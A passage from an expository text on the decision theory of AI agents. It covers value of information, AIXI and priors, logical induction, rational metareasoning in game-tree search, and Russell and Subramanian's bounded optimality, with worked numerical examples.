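The two sides are equal only if $j^*$ remains a best act after every result that can occur.

For the noisy device, one free reading before the first step would raise the expected value of each press from 0.6 to 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, a gain of 2 points over ten presses. The real look takes the place of one press, which would have been worth 0.8, so its net value is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2.

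A single reading that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because pressing a would be at least as good as pressing b after either result. Two such readings have some value, because two B's in a row make b the better button. Over thirty steps, the expected score is 18.1 points for a device that takes two readings, 18 for one that takes none, and 17.4 for one that stops after the first. A designer who evaluated each reading separately would therefore never have the device take the first. Planning over the device's whole life avoids this mistake, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues call what their agents do more complex than an ordinary value-of-information calculation.

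### When free information does harm

Good's theorem assumes that the agent knows in advance that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. It also assumes that the observation changes neither the state nor the available acts. Skyrms illustrates how this second assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tests it by lighting it and so uses it up.

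Other people can break this condition too. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their fields, each with equal probability. A full harvest is worth 10 to either farmer, half a harvest 8, and none 0. If neither knows which field will flood, they agree to share the surviving crop, and each gets 8. If one of them secretly reads a reliable forecast, that farmer refuses to share when the forecast is good for their own field and gets 10, and otherwise shares and gets 8, for an average of 9. But if the neighbour knows that the farmer has read the forecast, the neighbour can infer from an offer to share that the farmer's field will flood, and refuses. They then never share, and the farmer's average falls to 5.

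Sometimes the knowledge itself is harmful. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but can first read a plot summary that names the villain. The reader sensibly skips the summary because it would spoil the novel.

The possible observations must also be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Pettigrew gives the example of a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can take a bet that gains 3 points if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without an answer, you should decline, because the bet loses a third of a point on average. If you take the answer literally, you give teal a probability of one half whichever answer you hear, so you always accept and lose a third of a point on average.

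A perfectly rational agent avoids this mistake. Its perceptual filter gives exactly one percept in each state, and it takes the percept as evidence that the state is one of those that produce it. When it hears "teal or ochre", it concludes that the handkerchief is ochre and declines. When it hears "rose or teal", it accepts and gains half a point on average. Its expected gain over all three colours is a third of a point.

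Lastly, the theorem depends on expected utility. In some other theories of choice under uncertainty, the chooser considers a range of probabilities instead of a single set and picks the act with the best worst case. Pettigrew uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls to show that free information can then be unwelcome. Thirty balls are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on yellow or black has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on yellow or red could be as low as 1/3, so a worst-case chooser takes the first bet. But suppose the chooser will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, black could have a probability of zero while red has at least 1/3, so the chooser bets on yellow or red. Judged before the observation, the guaranteed chance of winning therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

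Perfect rationality does not rely on the theorem, because the argmax is over both agent functions that look and ones that don't. When looking does harm, the best agent function doesn't look. The farmer's, for example, doesn't read the forecast if the neighbour is watching.

### Exploration without curiosity

An agent explores when it acts partly to find out what will happen. A designer does not have to add a preference for exploring, because exploration follows from maximising utility. The two-button device's utility function counts only points, and looking scores none, but the device looks first because what it learns can help it score more on the nine presses that follow.

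In general, every action both changes the world and gathers information, so Kaelbling and colleagues do not divide actions into these two kinds. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that hits a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. If the device's percepts included its points, its first press could also serve both purposes. Pressing a would have the highest expected score and also be the best experiment available. The device would keep pressing a if it scored and switch to b if it didn't. This earns 10 points in setting A and 9 in B, or 9.6 on average, which is better than a perfect look.

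Some researchers have built the motive to explore directly into an agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise for its own sake. Such a motive can lower the score of an agent that is supposed to earn points. If the noisy device received a large enough bonus for each surprising reading, it would keep looking for its whole life, because readings that are wrong one time in five never become fully predictable. The perfectly rational device stops looking when another look is worth less than a press.

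An exploration bonus may still help a program that cannot plan far enough ahead to calculate the value of gathering information. The bonus would then compensate for limited computation, so the definition of perfect rationality does not need to include it.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these results depend on the designer's prior, the probabilities the designer starts with. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the distribution over environments is part of the designer's problem, like the utility function. The designer of the mail sorter can estimate this distribution from past mail. Kaelbling and colleagues also assume a correct model of the world, so the beliefs match the true frequencies of the states.

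A poor prior can prevent a device from getting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the designer of the ten-step device sets the probability of A at 0.9. Always pressing a then has an expected score of 9. A device that looks first has only nine steps left in which to score, so its expected score is at most 9 with a perfect look and lower with a noisy one. The perfectly rational device for this prior presses a ten times without looking. If the setting is really B, it scores nothing and never receives a percept that would reveal the mistake.

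For a sorting machine, a designer can at least collect more mail. An agent meant to cope with any environment whatever needs a prior over all of them, and Hutter's AIXI is the best-known proposal. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight according to its simplicity and averages their predictions:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu$$

$K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment's percepts. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The sum includes every computable environment and some that programs can only approximate. As percepts arrive, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the environments under which they were more probable. AIXI acts to maximise expected utility under $\xi$. It is perfectly rational for this prior if the agent is outside the environment it reasons about, but no computer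 can run it.

The weights depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. Changing the language alters $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. For an observer who only predicts what comes next, enough data will usually outweigh this difference. An agent can rely on this less, because its actions determine which data it gets.

In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a language in which AIXI follows an arbitrary fixed rule as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a minimum. In that language, one of the simplest environments gives zero reward forever after any departure from the rule. AIXI therefore never departs from the rule, and never finds out whether doing so would really have that result.

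The same thing can happen to the device with the perfect look. Suppose its prior includes a probability $h$ that looking breaks the machine, so that it earns nothing afterwards. Always pressing a is still worth 6, while looking first is worth $9(1-h)$. If $h$ is above 1/3, the device never looks. Its percepts are then the same whether or not looking is dangerous, so Bayes's rule leaves $h$ unchanged.

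Perfect rationality is thus always relative to a prior. The definition identifies the best way to act given a distribution over environments, but does not test the distribution itself. Calling an agent perfectly rational without naming the prior therefore tells us little about how it will behave.

### Probability that goes missing

Some of the programs in the mixture that makes up AIXI's prior stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept can therefore add up to less than one. In a simple example from Wyeth and Hutter, a predictor gives each of the two possible first symbols, 0 and 1, a probability of 1/4, so half the probability is missing.

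One interpretation is that the missing half is the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means death. Another is that the predictor leaves that half unassigned. Any way of distributing it over the possible continuations is then equally admissible, so the agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single set. Under this second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter use the distribution that is worst for the agent, as the chooser in Ellsberg's problem does.

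They illustrate the first interpretation with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a discount of $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

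So if missing probability means death, the agent should prefer action 1.

Wyeth and Hutter note that if a break in the predictions means ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth more than 2/3. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent is therefore sure of at least 1 at each step, which is worth 1 in total. It also has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving an extra 1 at step $t$, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

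The death and worst-case interpretations differ in how they score a history that breaks off. Both count the rewards the agent has already received. The death interpretation adds nothing more, while the worst-case interpretation adds the lowest rewards that could have followed. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal when zero is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then adds nothing.

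This makes the death interpretation sensitive to where zero lies on the reward scale, a choice that otherwise hardly matters. Subtracting 1 from both rewards leaves action 1 with a reward of 0 and action 2 with a reward of 1. For agents that cannot die, this lowers every score by the same amount and changes no decision. Under the death interpretation, action 1 is now worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3, so the preference reverses. The worst-case values also become 0 and 1/3, but action 2 was already ahead by 1/3 before the change. A designer who treats missing probability as death therefore has to decide how good death is compared with each reward, because the choice of zero point determines this even if the designer doesn't intend it to.

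Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with more general utility functions over histories, including histories that end. They require these functions to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens very late in a history can change its utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best agent function. For example, suppose an agent that lives forever can collect a single prize, worth $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$, with no discount for waiting. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it earns nothing if it waits forever.

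They do not claim to have settled which interpretation is right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

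## The cost of computing a decision

A card player who can't see the top card of a shuffled deck lacks information. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of a different kind of ignorance. Someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already know, but most people wouldn't work it out in time.

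A perfectly rational agent would not know which card is on top, but it would win the £100 for factoring 82,717. It cannot identify the card because it receives the same percept whichever card is on top, like the two-button device before its first look. The number on the screen is also a percept, but it has the same factors every time it appears. Some agent functions have "181 and 457" in that row of the table, and the argmax picks one of them. The work needed to fill in the table does not affect the choice.

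*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty. In its example, a computer's output might depend on a coin toss that you didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. You might give even odds in both cases, but you have to look at the coin to find out how it landed, whereas you could calculate the digit without observing anything more.

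### Logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. People are not logically omniscient. Doyle (1992) points out in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* that they often accept a statement while denying one of its consequences, yet the theory of rational choice assumes that they never do.

The assumption comes from the rules of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A:

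$$P(A) \leq P(B)$$

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is true in every possible state of the world, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain about the digit. Similarly, a belief state can't represent uncertainty about the factors of 82,717, because they are the same in every state of the world.

In chess, the best move in every position follows from the rules. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Schwarz concludes that two ideal players who cared only about winning would never start a game. One would resign before the first move, or they would agree to a draw.

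Schwarz explains that such a player has no need to calculate, because it already assigns probability 1 to whatever its evidence implies. If calculating has any drawback, the player does better to act at once. A perfectly rational agent can still gain enough from an observation to justify making it, but it gains nothing from a computation.

One defence of the probability rules is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that you don't can also be sure of winning. If the digit is a 7 and you think it is equally likely to be odd or even, the bookmaker can sell you a bet on "even" for 50 cents that pays a dollar if you are right. A bookmaker who has peeked at the top card is just as sure to win, but that isn't a Dutch book under this argument, because another card could have been on top.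 By this standard, someone who hasn't computed the digit is irrational, while someone who hasn't seen the card is only uninformed.

The philosopher Ian Hacking complained about this in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, using a bet on a remote digit of π much like Good's. A person who fully complied with the theory would have to compute the digit even if that cost more than the prize. Hacking asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. He and others explored one remedy, which is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the agent has proved that A implies B.

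That excuses the person for not knowing the digit, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what probability to assign before there is a proof. Without a further rule, a person could be 99% sure that each remote digit is a 7 and give up this belief only one digit at a time.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Some of mathematicians' opinions about things they can't yet prove seem better than others. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Their theory, logical induction, is an attempt to explain what makes such opinions reasonable.

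"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The traders' strategies must be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

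The digits of π show how the criterion constrains prices. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 15 cents for all large n. A trader can sell a share on each of these digits for 15 cents and pay out an average of about 10, since about one share in ten pays a dollar. The trader's profits grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Once the deductive process works out a particular digit, the price of that share moves towards zero or a dollar, so the probability changes without any new observation of the world.

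A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them case by case. For example, if a program always produces outputs within a certain range, the inductor's prices come to reflect this even for inputs on which the program would take far too long to run.

The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books. It rules out winning indefinitely by a method that is quick to compute, but a bookmaker who has done a long computation to find one digit can still win a bet on it.

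Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices that it cannot exploit. The paper collects 17 desirable properties from earlier work. The algorithm has the first 12, including consistent beliefs in the limit and trust in its own future beliefs. No algorithm could have all 17, because some are incompatible.

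Two of the missing properties matter a great deal for an agent that has to act: efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the statements that bear on a decision. The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A person who has to bet on a digit of π would eventually get a sensible probability from it, but no guidance on whether the digit is worth computing.

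### The right move, too late

A function can be computable but not feasible if computing it takes so long that an agent could never use the answer. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Alpha-beta search, a standard method, lets it skip lines of play that can't affect the result, but an enormous number remain. The search is finite, so the program eventually finds the best move against perfect play.

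In a tournament, though, a player who runs out of time loses. A traditional chess clock has a small flag that drops when this happens. The falling flag is a percept like any other, but Russell and Subramanian point out that their program ignores it. The program keeps searching the position it was given at the start, even after it has lost. If the search takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, as they suggest it might, a move due in three minutes arrives after about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years.

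The program is correct in that it returns the right move for the position it was given, but its agent function is very bad because nearly every row of the table contains "do nothing". The perfectly rational agent function has a good move in those rows, and no program on an ordinary computer can produce all of those moves in time. That function is therefore infeasible, even though a program can eventually compute each of its moves.

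Calculative rationality fails for this reason. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that it sets requirements for computability but not for complexity. The chess program meets the standard, yet it runs out of time in every game it plays and loses.

Calculative rationality is a harmless standard where delay does not matter. It may also be a fair guide in simple enough environments, and in 1987 Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested restricting the problems so that calculative and perfect rationality coincide. Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued against this in 1991. A more common defence is that researchers can begin with a program that is right in principle and then speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are poor starting points, though they admit they have not proved it. Calculative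 rationality also does not measure speed, so researchers cannot use it to judge which shortcuts are worth the mistakes they cause.

Doyle gives an extreme example of a shortcut, in which an agent can either calculate the right choice or flip a coin. With unlimited time, calculating is better. If the calculation would take longer than the time available, and a late answer is as worthless as a wrong one, flipping the coin is better. When there are two options and one is right, the coin flip succeeds half the time, while the calculation always finishes too late.

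### Computations as actions

Choosing between the coin and the calculation is itself a decision, and metalevel rationality applies decision theory to it. The agent treats each possible computation as an action, whose benefit is a better choice and whose cost is usually time. Let $\hat U(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of the utility of action $a$, and $\hat U_c(a)$ its estimate after computation $c$. The value of the computation is

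$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat U_c(a)\big] - \max_a \hat U(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the utility the agent can expect if it computes and then takes the action that looks best, and the second is the utility it can expect if it acts now. Horvitz and his co-workers use the same idea in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, where the value of computation is the gain in the utility of the decision minus the cost of the extra computation. This subtraction works only if the gain and the cost can be separated. If waiting also changes how good each action is, the agent has to evaluate every action at the time it would take it.

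A delivery robot can take either a road or a footpath. The road takes 27 minutes. The footpath has two legs, and the robot's map contains everything needed to calculate how long each leg takes, but each calculation takes half a minute. In the robot's experience, a leg is equally likely to take 10 or 20 minutes, whatever the other leg takes. The footpath's expected time is therefore 30 minutes, so the road looks better.

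Before choosing a route, the robot can calculate how long the first leg of the footpath will take. If the answer is 10 minutes, the expected time for the footpath falls to 25 minutes, two minutes less than the road. If the answer is 20, the robot takes the road, as it would have done without the calculation. The calculation saves one minute on average and takes half a minute, so its net value is +0.5 minutes.

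If the first leg takes 10 minutes, the whole footpath takes either 20 minutes or 30. A robot that works out how long the second leg takes can choose the footpath in the first case and the road in the second, for an average of 23.5 minutes instead of 25. The calculation takes 0.5 minutes and saves 1.5, so it is worth doing.

If the first leg takes 20 minutes, the footpath takes at least 30 and can't be better than the road, however long the second leg takes. Computing the second leg's time then has a value of −0.5, so the robot should stop computing and take the road.

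| Way of deciding | Average minutes, including thinking |
|---|---|
| Take the road at once | 27 |
| Work out both legs, then choose | 26.25 |
| Work out the first leg, and the second only if the first is short | 26 |
| Make the right choice with no thinking time | 25.25 |

The last row shows the perfectly rational robot. The robot in the third row always picks the same route, and loses 0.75 minutes on average only because computing takes time. How much it should compute depends on how fast it computes. If it needed more than 70 seconds to work out each leg, it would do better to take the road at once.

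Evaluating computations one at a time can go wrong, as it can with weak readings. Suppose the road takes 24 minutes. Even if the first leg is short, the footpath still has an expected time of 25 minutes, so working out that leg alone can't change the choice, and its value is −0.5. But if the leg is short, the robot can go on to work out the second. Overall, it will find a footpath that takes only 20 minutes a quarter of the time. This plan averages 23.75 minutes including thinking, slightly better than the road. A robot that looks only one computation ahead misses this plan. It can stop too early, though it never starts a computation that it estimates to be a waste of time.

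In this example, "equally likely" is a probability about something the map already determines. A logically omniscient robot would be certain of the actual times, so it couldn't have such a probability. Calculating the value of a computation therefore requires giving up logical omniscience and getting the probabilities another way. The robot estimates them from earlier legs, which is much cruder than logical induction but fast enough to use.

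### Choosing what to search

Russell and Eric Wefald built this idea into game-playing programs. Such a program gives each position a rough score, called an evaluation, and improves its estimate of a move by searching the positions that might follow. An ordinary program searches every line of play to a fixed depth, except those that alpha-beta search can skip. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program, MGSS*, that instead chooses its search steps in order of estimated value. At Othello, it soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while expanding significantly fewer positions.

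MGSS* estimates the value of each step of computation as if it were the last before the move, the same shortcut that misled the robot when the road took 24 minutes. Russell and Wefald show that this assumption does not hold in general. The success of MGSS* at Othello is therefore evidence that a rough estimate of the value of computation can be good enough, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate.

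Russell refined the method in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. The new program, MGSS2, decides whether to examine each single successor of a position, where MGSS* had to generate all of them at once. Suppose the best move so far has a value of $\alpha$, and the program considers searching further below a rival move. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the rival's value after the search, the expected benefit is

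$$\int_\alpha^\infty p(x)\,(x - \alpha)\,dx$$

Searching a rival move further helps only if it raises that move's value above $\alpha$, because otherwise the program plays the same move as before. Suppose the current best move is worth $\alpha = 5$ and the rival is worth 3. Further search has an 80% chance of leaving the rival at 3, a 10% chance of raising it to 9 and a 10% chance of lowering it to −3. The expected benefit is 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4, so the search is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

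Many searches have no benefit. If the opponent already has a reply that limits the rival move to a value of 2, examining the opponent's other replies cannot raise that value, so the program can skip them. The program keeps taking the step with the highest value net of cost until no step has a positive net value, then plays the move that looks best.

Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta search at two depths. MGSS2 and the depth-two search each won eight games, and MGSS2 examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against the depth-six search, MGSS2 won six games and lost two, and it examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to establish which program plays better, and Russell calls the results preliminary. Russell also adjusted the cost of time for each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent.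 The position counts don't include the time MGSS2 takes to select which positions to examine.

Later game programs often estimate a move by simulating many games that begin with it. Designers commonly chose which move to simulate next with methods for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play. Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, argue that this is the wrong model, because the gambler keeps the winnings from every play, while a simulated win is useful only if it helps the program choose its actual move. If one move is already well understood and another is uncertain, it can be better to simulate the uncertain one, even though the known move wins more often.

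They proved that if each computation lowers utility by $c$, the expected number of computations an optimal program does is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. This is because computing can't improve the decision more than knowing the answer would, and an optimal program never expects to lose more utility by computing than it gains. For the robot with the 27-minute road, knowing both times in advance would save 1.75 minutes and each calculation takes half a minute, so it should expect to do at most 3.5 calculations. It does 1.5 on average.

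Hay and his co-authors give an example in which an optimal program may never reach a decision. Suppose a program is choosing between two moves, and each simulation favours one or the other by the same amount. If the results alternate forever, the program keeps returning to even odds, and if another simulation was worth running the first time, it is worth running every time. Because the expected number of computations is limited, such an endless run has a probability of zero. Hay and his co-authors also derived approximate rules for choosing simulations, which did better than bandit methods in simple decision problems and in Go.

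### The regress

Comparing the ways of deciding in the delivery example also takes computation. If the robot has to make the comparison itself before each delivery and needs more than a minute for it, it loses more than the minute that the best method saves. It would have done better to take the road without comparing the methods. But estimating whether the comparison is worthwhile also takes time, and the same question arises about that estimate.

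The regress argument against metalevel rationality is that choosing computations optimally is itself a decision problem, and solving it takes computation that the agent can control only by solving another decision problem. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing computations is often harder than making the original decision. For example, a chess program has a few dozen moves to choose from, but a vast number of orders in which it could examine the positions that follow.

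Doyle replies that the regress is short in practice. An agent usually has some useful information about how to decide, less about how to decide how to decide, and almost none beyond that. Most systems therefore rely on well-chosen defaults at the first or second level. People do too. For example, a soldier who hears the whistle of a shell dives to the ground without first calculating whether the shell is dangerous, because diving usually does little harm and stopping to calculate could be fatal.

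The search programs support this reply, since they gained from a crude form of control that took little computation. So do tools for automated machine learning, which look for a good learning algorithm and settings for a given data set. Testing a candidate takes a lot of computation, so the order matters. Two of these tools, auto-sklearn and ML-Plan, manage their search without an endless series of levels. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe how auto-sklearn begins with candidates that worked well on earlier data sets, while ML-Plan decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones.

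The reply shows that the regress need not stop anyone from building a useful agent, but it doesn't show what would make the agent rational. Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that existing tools do not control their own reasoning in a provably optimal way, and Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that the usual approximations are optimal in any sense. An approximation that works better than fixed-depth search could still be far from the best available.

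When an agent stops deliberating at one level, it in effect settles the decisions at all the higher levels. Doyle considers calling the stopping point rational if the agent endorses the result, given the beliefs and preferences it then has. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called such decisions "ratified". But an agent can meet this standard and still do badly. For example, a robot that wrongly believes footpaths are never quicker would endorse taking the road every time, even when a footpath would be faster.

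Another option is to replace the tower of decisions with a single decision. Doyle cites a 1989 result by Barton Lipman that such towers are equivalent to decisions at a single level. However, that decision can be enormous or even uncomputable, so the agent is no better off.

Metalevel rationality can't itself justify an approximation. For any chess position, some sequence of searches leads to the best move the program could have found in the time available, and on Russell and Subramanian's reading, a metalevel-rational player carries out that sequence. It might be a short search that goes straight to the winning line. The rules of chess and the program's code determine which sequence this is, so the player needs a kind of logical omniscience to know where to look. A real program lacks that omniscience and will waste some of its time, which is a mistake when judged on that position alone.

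A designer needs a way to compare, for example, a careful controller that takes a tenth of the available time with a crude one that takes almost none. The comparison has to count both the time spent on control and the quality of the moves, over all the positions the program will encounter. Russell and Subramanian therefore score the whole program, including its controller, which is the step from metalevel rationality to bounded optimality.

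## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Before a designer can score a whole program, they have to specify the machine that runs it. Russell and Subramanian define a machine $M$ as a fixed interpreter. At each time step it turns a program $l$, the program's internal state $I$ and the latest percept $O$ into a new internal state and an action:

$$M(l, I(t), O(t)) = \langle I(t+1), A(t) \rangle$$

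The internal state is whatever the program carries over to the next step, such as a stored price or a half-finished calculation. The machine's memory is finite, so the set of programs it can run, $\mathcal{L}_M$, is finite too.

On a given machine, each program produces one agent function, $\text{Agent}(l, M)$. To find it, one would run the program from its initial state on every possible sequence of percepts and note the action at each step. The agent functions of all the machine's programs make up its feasible set:

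$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \}$$

The value of a program is the value of the agent function it produces, $V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = V(\text{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E})$. The definitions of perfect rationality and bounded optimality can now stand side by side:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{f} \, V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

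Both definitions use the same utility function, environments, environment probabilities and percepts. They differ only in that $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the best of all agent functions, while $l_{\text{opt}}$ is a program that produces the best of the feasible ones. A bounded-optimal program therefore never scores higher than $f_{\text{opt}}$, and it scores the same if $f_{\text{opt}}$ is feasible.

### A device with too little memory

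The two-button device shows how much can be lost with a smaller set. Suppose again that it runs for ten steps, that setting A has a probability of 0.6 and that a look always reveals the correct setting. Every percept is blank except the one after a look. The machine can always choose an action within one step, but it has very little memory.

| Internal states available | Best program | Score in A | Score in B | Expected score |
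|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always press a | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | Look; after seeing A, press a from then on; after seeing B, press b once and look again | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 3 | Look once, then press the matching button | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A program with one internal state has no memory, so when it receives a blank percept it can't tell whether it has ever looked. If it looks whenever the percept is blank, it spends half its life looking and earns 5, which is worse than always pressing a. A program with two internal states can remember that it saw A, but then it can't distinguish having seen B from not having looked. A program with three states can do what the perfectly rational device does.

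These machines are small enough to check by brute force. The one-state machine has 27 programs and the two-state machine has 46,656.

A realistic machine has too many possible programs to check this way. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

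Finiteness also guarantees a best program in some cases where there is no best agent function. One example is the immortal agent that could always get a larger prize by waiting one more step. If a real machine has $N$ internal states and receives the same percept at every step, it must collect the prize within $N$ steps or repeat itself forever. The best program waits as long as any program on that machine can before collecting.

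### Programs built from decision procedures

Russell and Subramanian wanted to show that it is possible to construct a bounded-optimal program and prove it optimal. Engineers in optimal control do something similar for controllers, but they usually assume the controller computes instantly. Russell and Subramanian count the computing time, and make the problem manageable by restricting the environment and the machine.

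The environment is episodic, like the mail sorter's. Each episode ends with an action, after which the environment resets at random.

A program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures. Each procedure takes the percept from the start of an episode, runs for a time $t_i$ and recommends an action. Its quality $q_i$ is the expected utility of taking that action at the start of the episode. The machine runs the procedures in order. When it has to act, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

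Suppose there are three procedures:

- Quick has a quality of 0.3 and takes 2 seconds.
- Medium has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- Slow has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds available, that procedure is Medium. Running Quick first would take 2 seconds and make Medium miss the deadline. Even if there were time for both, the machine would use only Medium's recommendation.

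Other tasks have no deadline, but every second has a fixed cost $c$, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running. The best program is then the single procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. Slow is best if $c$ is below 0.08, Quick is best if $c$ is between 0.08 and 0.15, and none of the three is worth running if $c$ is above 0.15. Medium is never the best choice, although it is the best for any known deadline from 5 seconds up to 7. So changing only the timing of the rewards can change which program is best for the same machine and procedures.

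### A deadline at an unknown time

The mail sorter's deadline is the arrival of the next envelope, which comes at a random time. Russell and Subramanian assume that a special percept, called a herald, announces the deadline and that the machine can act as soon as it receives the herald. They leave aside deadlines that come without warning, and give the example of a researcher who keeps improving a paper and may at any moment find that someone else has published the result.

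With a random deadline, it can pay to run several procedures, because a rough answer is useful if the deadline comes early. Put the procedures in order of increasing quality, and let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th one finishes. If $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$, the value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_{i} (q_i - q_{i-1})\,\big(1 - P_d(T_i)\big), \qquad q_0 = 0$$

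Each procedure contributes the improvement it makes on the one before it, multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Quick alone finishes in time with probability 0.8 and scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Medium alone scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Slow alone scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If Medium follows Quick, it finishes after 7 seconds, so it adds 0.2 with probability 0.3. The sequence scores 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, a fifth more than the best single procedure.

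The deadline is 5 seconds on average. A designer who assumed it was always 5 seconds would run Medium alone and lose that gain.

Running Quick first delays Medium by 2 seconds. Compared with running Medium alone, the sequence gains 0.3 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, and loses 0.2 if it falls between 5 and 7. In Russell and Subramanian's version of this example, Quick has a quality of only 0.2. The gain and loss then cancel, so the sequence and Medium alone both score 0.25.

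The best program also depends on the machine's speed. On a machine twice as fast, with the same random deadline, Quick followed by Slow would score 0.49, more than any other sequence.

### Finding the best sequence

We can try every sequence of three procedures, but 40 procedures have far too many sequences to try. We can rule out most of them, because a worse procedure that runs after a better one never changes the action and only delays whatever follows. An optimal program can therefore always run its procedures from worst to best. We still have to choose which procedures to include, and with 40 procedures there are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possibilities.

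Russell and Subramanian avoid going through them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences out of the best short ones. This works because the value of adding a procedure depends only on the quality of the last procedure and the time at which the new one will finish. Number the procedures by quality and let $S(i, t)$ be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$. Then

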